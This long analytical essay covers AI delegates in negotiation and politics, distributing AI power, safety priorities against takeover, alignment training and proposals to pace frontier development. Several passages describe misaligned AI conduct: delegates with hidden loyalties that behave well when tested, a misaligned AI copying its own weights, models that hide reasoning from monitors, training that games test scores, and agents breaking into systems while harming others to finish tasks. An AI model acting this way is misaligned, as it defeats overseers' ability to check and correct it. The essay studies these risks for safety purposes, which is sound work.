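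A later study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), found that the stronger model doesn't always win. It ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the level of demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually took more of the surplus. But when the companies' best models faced one another, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as a buyer. The weakest group of models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did when its models bargained with copies of themselves.

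The outcome depended most on how much each side lost by waiting. Liang and Xu told the agents how much the value of a deal would shrink with each further round. In the contests between the companies' best models, buyers who lost 10% a round got 81% of the surplus against sellers who lost 60% a round. When the rates were reversed, buyers got 46%. These rates were only instructions in a prompt, but the side that lost more by waiting was in a similar position to Krier's poor farmer, whose need for cash would weaken any delegate's bargaining position. The experiment deliberately left out the safeguards that companies normally use, such as cost databases and human approval, so it probably overstates how often a supervised agent would accept a bad deal.

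Knowing more doesn't reliably help an agent either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that the better-informed side got less of the surplus with all five models it tested. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents understood it, but often made concessions without getting anything in return, and the opening offers largely determined the results. These studies suggest that a delegate could know its user very well and still represent them badly, though both used simulated negotiations, which leave out the reputations and repeated dealings that shape many real ones.

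Krier doubts that unequal delegates will remain a problem, because computing gets cheaper and a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The phone comparison works if one good delegate is as useful as a thousand. Sharp and colleagues point out that people may also differ in how many agents they can run, and several agents can search for options in parallel. A firm could use hundreds of agents to find the weak points in a contract, while its customer has only one delegate to check it. Each extra copy of the same agent adds less than the one before, however, so the customer may not need hundreds too.

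### Whom a delegate serves

A capable delegate may still work partly for someone other than its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. For example, an AI travel agent might book a decent hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, without showing the user a better offer. If a developer built a secret loyalty into a popular model, millions of delegates could share it.

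Krier expects competition to solve most of this. He thinks users will quickly identify and abandon delegates that exploit them, because switching will be very easy. Anthropic's experiment is evidence against that, since people didn't notice even a large difference in the prices their agents obtained. Anthropic found the gap only by running the same market several times with different agents. Independent testers could run such comparisons for the public, but a delegate with a hidden loyalty might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

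Delegates that don't depend on a provider are often weaker. Sharp and colleagues note that people who use a model on its provider's servers may have little control over updates and can lose access. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone who relied on it as a delegate would have had to find another. People with the fewest alternatives are likely to depend most on their delegates, so interruptions would hurt them most. Running a model on the user's own device, as Buterin proposes, avoids this risk. But models small enough for a home graphics card can be up to a year behind the frontier, and if AI is improving quickly, they may be much more than "slightly" weaker than the persuaders they face.

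The other side of a negotiation can also interfere with a delegate. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) reports that online platforms can block a user's agent or give it worse service, often secretly. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service, and an executive at X threatened to ban people who experimented with it. A legal standard emerging from a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity would require an agent to have permission from the platform as well as the user. A shop could then refuse to deal with delegates that bargain well for their users.

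Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them only to prevent specific harms, using the least restrictive means. This right would protect delegates from the firms they bargain with, but providers could still change their own delegates or shut them down.

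### Delegates as political representatives

Political delegates pose a further problem, because a model's own opinions can replace those of the people it represents. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) studied this on a public website where agents debate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, writes opinions for them and ranks proposed statements. The site then uses the rankings to choose a statement the group can accept.

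When agents worked from their notes alone, their opinions in the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum. When they first interviewed the user about the topic, the average was 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests that the models were partly expressing their own views, although the comparison includes only 33 opinions written after an interview on the topic. It also doesn't test whether each user would have agreed with what the agent wrote, which is the most important test.

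A delegate that uses its own judgement may drift further from its user's views. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models to vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. The models either predicted how each person would vote or judged what would serve that person's interests. On disputed issues, GPT-4o's predictions matched the model's own position 63% of the time. When it judged people's interests and gave most weight to the long term, the figure rose to 83%. Across the models tested, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccines and carbon emissions, the same method moved votes towards the experts' view. Using an AI's judgement could therefore make voting better informed, but it could also give a few models great influence over contested questions. Because the voters were fictional,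 the study could not test whether real people would object to the votes cast for them.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adds that delegates can improve estimates of what the public wants overall while representing some citizens much less accurately than others. It also warns of "political deskilling", in which people who trust their delegates stop trying to understand the issues they vote on. They would keep their votes but might no longer notice when a delegate misused those votes. Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw anything their agents have written, and sends them a weekly email about an action that may have misrepresented them. Such checks work only if people read the emails and still have opinions to compare with the delegate's.

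### Separate agents or a shared one

Even loyal delegates can produce poor results for their users as a group. In four settings, including the shared computing budget described earlier, Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent acting for everyone with a separate agent for each user. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something scarce but left room for compromise. Separate agents did worse in all four settings.

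In one setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the patients they displaced needed new ones. A single Claude Opus 5 agent arranged both in 84% of cases, compared with 71% for separate agents. In another setting, programmers needed their fixes merged before a software release. The single agent achieved 92% of the best possible value, compared with 81% for separate agents.

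In the fourth setting, the closest to everyday life, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. In nearly every completed order, someone sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request.

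Some of these problems had simple fixes. When the ordering system prevented agents from paying until they had read their messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without this change. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate delegates can therefore match or outperform a shared agent, at least when somebody designs good rules for the system where they interact.

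The experiments didn't test the main reason for wanting separate delegates, which is to protect people from whoever controls a shared agent. The single agent treated everyone's requests as its own job, and it had no owner who might favour one user or exploit them all. The scores measured how much the group achieved, not who could refuse an outcome or replace the agent. The results are evidence that today's delegates coordinate badly, but they don't show that people would be safer with one AI managing their affairs.

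Delegates can also interfere with one another because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the same model shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6 on average. The average fell to 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, but rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number, apparently because the different numbers helped identical agents make different choices. Giving agents different numbers also worked with Gemini, but not with Haiku, whose agents chose the same option every time. The agents had no users with needs of their own, and such needs might have made the agents' choices more varied or brought them into conflict.

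### Distributing each new generation

A developer whose AI is far stronger than everyone's delegates may have no reason to share it. In 2026, Michael Dickens, who would prefer to pause frontier development, outlined a gradual scheme meant to avoid this. Everyone first gets an assistant that is capable but not superintelligent. Developers then build a slightly better AI, keeping the improvement too small for the new AI to defeat all the earlier ones combined. Everyone gets the new version, and the cycle repeats. A developer that kept a new version for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win.

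The largest safe step depends on how many copies the developer can run and how well the delegates work together. Suppose M equal AIs are together only √M times as strong as one, as in the earlier example where nine were as strong as three. A million delegates would then be 1,000 times as strong as one delegate. A developer's 100,000 copies of a new model would together be about 316 times as strong as one copy, so the developer would win if each copy were more than about 3.2 times as strong as a delegate. If only a tenth of the delegates joined the fight, any improvement would be enough. Copies under a single command might also cooperate better than delegates with a million different owners, which would make the safe step even smaller.

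The delegates would also have to keep working during the conflict. If most of them ran on the leading developer's servers, the developer could switch off the coalition meant to restrain it. The scheme therefore needs delegates that run on computers the developer doesn't control, which again raises the question of whether they would be strong enough.

Dickens gives the gradual approach perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of working. He doubts that it would help where attack is easier than defence, because a few malicious people could do catastrophic damage with their own delegates. Countries would also need to enforce a binding agreement to keep AI progress slow and prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, which would require ways to monitor chips and shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules. Dickens thinks the gradual approach would be riskier than an international pause and seems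 no easier to achieve.

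## Safety priorities that hold up whichever way takeover comes

Whether spreading AI power makes humanity safer depends partly on which danger is larger to begin with. Let A be the risk of disempowerment by a single dominant AI system, and B the risk from all other routes. If distribution cuts A by a fraction a and raises B by a fraction b, it lowers the total risk when

aA > bB.

Suppose that distribution halves A and raises B by half (a = b = 0.5).

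| | Single-system risk (A) | Other risks (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is larger | 10% → 5% | 5% → 7.5% | 15% → 12.5% |
| B is larger | 5% → 2.5% | 10% → 15% | 15% → 17.5% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But two people who agree that the total risk is 15% and agree about the effects of distribution could still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about where the risk comes from. The answer also depends on b. If distribution doubled the other risks, even the first case would only break even. Someone who also fears a small group controlling a dominant AI can count that danger in A, which makes distribution look better.

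Some safety measures help whichever way takeover comes. A measure that cut both risks by a fifth would lower the total from 15% to 12% in either case. A robust priority is a safety measure that lowers risk on at least one route to disempowerment and does not raise it much on any other. The definition allows small increases because they rarely outweigh the reduction. If a measure cut one risk by 30% and raised the other by 2%, it would do more harm than good only if the second risk were more than 15 times as large as the first.

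### Seven candidates

The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | One misaligned system | Several misaligned systems | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning each frontier system and checking it | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Little effect | Raises risk, unless the checks cover secret loyalties |
| Protecting weights from theft | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Little effect | Mixed |
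| Outside testing and disclosure | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Lowers it slightly | Lowers risk |
| Pacing development, with verification | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Delays it | Depends on who sets the pace |
| Hardening software and public health | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Little effect | Lowers it slightly |
| Keeping human authority over force, law and money | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it slightly | Lowers risk | Lowers risk, if many people share the authority |
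| Spreading control inside AI organisations | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it slightly | Little effect | Lowers risk |

Alignment helps most against the two kinds of AI takeover. Making each system less likely to be misaligned lowers the risk whether a catastrophe requires one misaligned system, a majority or all of them. Alignment would not have helped the ten freight companies, whose AIs already did what their owners asked. It could also help a small group seize power, since plotters need AIs that obey them. Alignment therefore holds up as a priority whichever way takeover comes only if developers also train AIs to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and if outsiders check AIs for secret loyalties.

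Good security makes it harder for thieves to copy a frontier model's weights and strip out its safeguards, and for a misaligned AI to copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that thieves could take a company's algorithmic discoveries and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model. Security also works against distribution, because it helps a dominant owner keep everyone else out. But theft is a poor way to share power, since the models go to whoever is best at stealing. A law can instead require a company to give others access.

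Outside testers might find misalignment, secret loyalties, or an unreleased model that puts a company much further ahead than the public realises. If companies also had to disclose how many of their decisions AIs make, people would get some warning of gradual disempowerment. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities, which is a reason to share some information with inspectors but not with rivals.

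Slower progress gives people more time for everything else in the table. It also shrinks the advantage of any given lead. But whoever sets the pace could exempt themselves. For example, a government might hold back private companies while continuing its own military project at full speed.

Defenders can strengthen software security and public health without knowing which AI will attack or who controls it. Clean indoor air and machine-checked proofs about software work equally well against a lone AI, a coalition or a terrorist. They do less against a president who already commands the army and doesn't need to hack anything.

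Keeping human authority means keeping people in jobs where a refusal matters, such as soldier, police officer, judge and approver of large payments. It is the only measure here aimed mainly at gradual disempowerment. It also obstructs a takeover, because an AI or a faction would have to persuade people it could otherwise replace. Competition makes keeping these people expensive, as the freight companies found, so the measure needs rules that bind competitors too. It backfires if "human authority" comes to mean one leader commanding a robot army.

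Inside an AI company, the equivalent is to prevent any one person from secretly changing a model's loyalties. The company could require several people to approve changes to training, keep records that executives can't erase, and give safety staff the same access to the best models that its leaders have. A misaligned AI would then also have to fool more people to manipulate its developer.

### Measures that trade one danger for another

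Some popular proposals fail the test because they lower the risk of takeover by one route but clearly raise it by another. Merging the leading projects would reduce the pressure to hurry but make a coup easier. Releasing weights without restriction weakens a would-be dictator's monopoly but gives everyone else copies that no one can withdraw. Someone confident about which danger is larger might still favour one of these proposals, but the case for it would depend on the break-even rule.

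Racing for a lead is harder to classify, because a careful developer might use the lead well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread because its rivals want to hire the same people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he runs a company that profits from leading. Even if he is right, such a lead is also a step towards one dominant developer.

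Broad surveillance has a similar problem. Watching everyone's messages and purchases might catch someone planning to release a pathogen, but it would also give a government, or an AI running the system, a tool for finding its opponents. Inspecting large data centres and tracking advanced chips involve far fewer people and reveal much less about them, so they can support a slowdown with less risk of repression.

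### How far alignment training carries over

If developers could align every frontier system reliably, both takeover routes would be much less dangerous. Experiments in 2026 give mixed evidence of how close they are. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training it on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

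Training on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it raised the model's score on that test without improving the results of separate audits. A developer can evidently improve a score without improving the model much, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose the tests and keep them private.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about alignment training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some training carries over and some doesn't. But developers can't yet predict which training will work in situations they haven't tested, such as a takeover attempt.

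Knowing about a flaw has not always been enough to remove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces that summer's break-ins partly to two faults in the Claude models, which tended to rationalise their actions and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in its published safety reports on earlier models. Better training does seem to reduce some misbehaviour, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5.

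A few months before the break-ins, an Anthropic researcher judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Good behaviour from today's models is limited evidence about systems that will be more capable and harder to check.

Checking AI models is already getting harder. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

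Distributing AI power may offer less protection if every laboratory depends on reading its models' written reasoning, because they could all become unable to detect misalignment at about the same time. Laboratories gain from sharing alignment methods that work, but they would be safer if they didn't all rely on the same way of checking their models.

### Buying time

Since nobody can yet align advanced AI reliably, many people in the industry want the option of slowing down. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement now has 1,386 signatories, and Nolan (2026) reported that they include senior executives. One signatory,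 Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

They turned to a government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories might both prefer slowing down together to both carrying on, but each gains by carrying on whatever its rival does, so neither slows down. A laboratory can still pause on its own, though. According to Axios, OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

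Amodei has proposed both rules for everyone and steps that Anthropic will take alone. In September he suggested that companies admit independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. In November he outlined a law with five elements:

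1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents "full recursive self-improvement", in which AIs build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. The government can pace the frontier by blocking releases, and even internal training or use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

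Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. It also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

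How much time would such measures buy? Most of the available estimates come from AI Futures Project's forecasting models.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Until AI can |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days | do dangerous things |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | fully automate AI research |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 4 weeks | do nearly all white-collar work |
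| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | fully automate AI research |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | do nearly all white-collar work |

These medians appear in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and have wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. They also used AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

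A waiting period adds so little time because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 60-day wait can still cause a 126-day delay, because slower research at each stage also postpones the next model. Delaying a training run has an even smaller effect, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues and the postponed run can use what its researchers learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of that effect is slightly too low.

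*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay was also meant to improve security and alignment, and its length doesn't measure whether it did. One commenter on the post notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which might matter more than the delay.

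The same is true of waiting periods. During the wait, a misaligned model has less opportunity to influence its successor, and testers have time to find the problem. That benefit could be large even if superintelligence arrives only a month later. But some flaws take longer than 14 days to find, especially those that appear only in long projects or large groups of agents. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

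Amodei writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first, and believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The uneven results of alignment training are a reason for doubt, but we can't tell from them how many more years people need.

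A US slowdown might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal. The American lead would then shrink by less than the months lost to the slowdown, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress.

### What to limit

People who agree on slowing down still disagree about what to limit. One option is to let a company proceed only if it can convince auditors that its model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might work less well than expected. Westover also doubts that anyone currently knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would then make contested judgements under heavy pressure to approve. Lifland agrees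 that these judgements will be messy, but still wants governments to have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first correct token (a word or piece of a word), p₂ to the second and so on up to N, its loss is

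L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, so laboratories would agree not to go below some value until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

A limit on pre-training perplexity is easier to check than an argument about safety, but companies could manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be very capable and still give every letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would then be infinite, so it would stay within any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

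The number also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. Anthropic prefers to combine measures of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does.

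A third option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities research starts at 64% of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AIs accelerates sharply. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

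Such a cap can be compatible with distributing access. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would exempt the computing that serves outside customers, partly because outside access spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do. A rule that slowed research by closing models to the public would leave the most capable AI in fewer hands.

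All these limits leave some progress unused. Under a perplexity limit, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't yet apply at full scale. Under a computing cap, companies would have chips that they could switch back to research. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could catch up with the old trend very quickly if it broke the rules or the rules lapsed. This especially endangers distribution, because a sudden jump by one company would leave its rivals too far behind to resist. Pacing is a robust priority only if the limits apply to everyone who could make that jump and people lift them gradually.

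### Training compute as a warning sign

Many plans for supervising AI use training computation to identify dangerous models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which makes this method less reliable. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

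The difference matters to inspectors because a smaller run needs fewer chips, which are much easier to hide. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of them 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations could be done in the same time with about 3,200.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this bad news for international agreements. The plan in *AI 2040*, for instance, would publish new algorithms, assuming that monitors watch every chip cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication could help a secret project. One commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a slowdown couldn't safely last as long.

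Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. The relevant figure for an agreement is how much computing the dangerous capabilities require, which could still be more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, so any fixed threshold would quickly become outdated.

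Computing limits are still useful because computing is, in Kaplan's view, perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A cap on a company's total research computing applies regardless of the size of any one training run. But it covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so a long slowdown would need better chip tracking and lower thresholds over time. McCandlish wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

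### Who would enforce the rules

Rules on pacing and testing do little unless somebody can enforce them, and an authority able to stop every AI company in the world could itself become the dominant power that supporters of distribution fear. This is a serious objection to an international slowdown, but it has less force against the other priorities. A hospital can install air filters, a programmer can prove that code is safe, and a country can keep human judges without asking a world government.

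The usual reply is that several parties can verify and enforce the rules together, as states might share authority over a single AI project. Verification is the easier part to share. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company sends an auditor a hash of each new version of a model and can then use that version only for safety tests until a waiting period ends. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and it changes if the weights change. Auditors in several countries could hold the hashes without holding the model. They could use a hash to confirm that a company filed a particular version on a certain date, but not to detect a version the company never filed, so inspectors would also need records of what its computers were doing.

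Those records can be misleading too. In the full version of the computing proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. That would weaken the cap, but the total would still be far below the 64% in their example.

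Several inspectors can be more reliable than one, depending on how they combine their verdicts. Suppose each inspector independently has a 70% chance of noticing a violation and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an innocent company.

| Who can trigger a response | Chance of catching a violation | Chance of accusing an innocent company |
|---|---|---|
| A single inspector | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of three inspectors | 97% | 14% |
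| Two of three inspectors | 78% | 0.7% |

An agreement could use both of the shared rules by letting any one of three inspectors demand a closer look, which is a small burden on an innocent company, and requiring two to agree before anyone imposes a penalty. Requiring two also protects against abuse. If each inspector independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two of the three were corrupt would be only 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single authority. The advantage shrinks if the inspectors depend on the same government or use the same AI model to read the records.

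The power to impose penalties is harder to share. A court can fine a company, but no court can force the United States or China to stop a national project, so enforcement would depend on the two governments threatening each other. They have made only a modest start on cooperation. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which could prevent misunderstandings but wouldn't let either side verify anything. Joint enforcement would therefore give the two governments a great deal of power. That power would be less concentrated than under a singleton, though it may not feel very different to people in other countries.

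Within a country, several authorities can already act separately. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving American states free to impose stricter rules in most areas. If a president let a favoured company ignore the federal rules, the company might still face state ones. Amodei also wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when they decide to block a model, so that they can't do it secretly or arbitrarily.

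Shared authority works worst in an emergency, when three inspectors might still be arguing while an AI spreads. The waiting-period proposal suggests a narrow exception. If a model were already causing damage and its developer had just trained a version that could counter it, an auditor could release the new version early, for that incident only. The body that sets the rules would then have to confirm or revoke the decision within a fixed number of days. This lets the auditor act quickly without keeping the power to do so, provided that the released AI can be switched off again.
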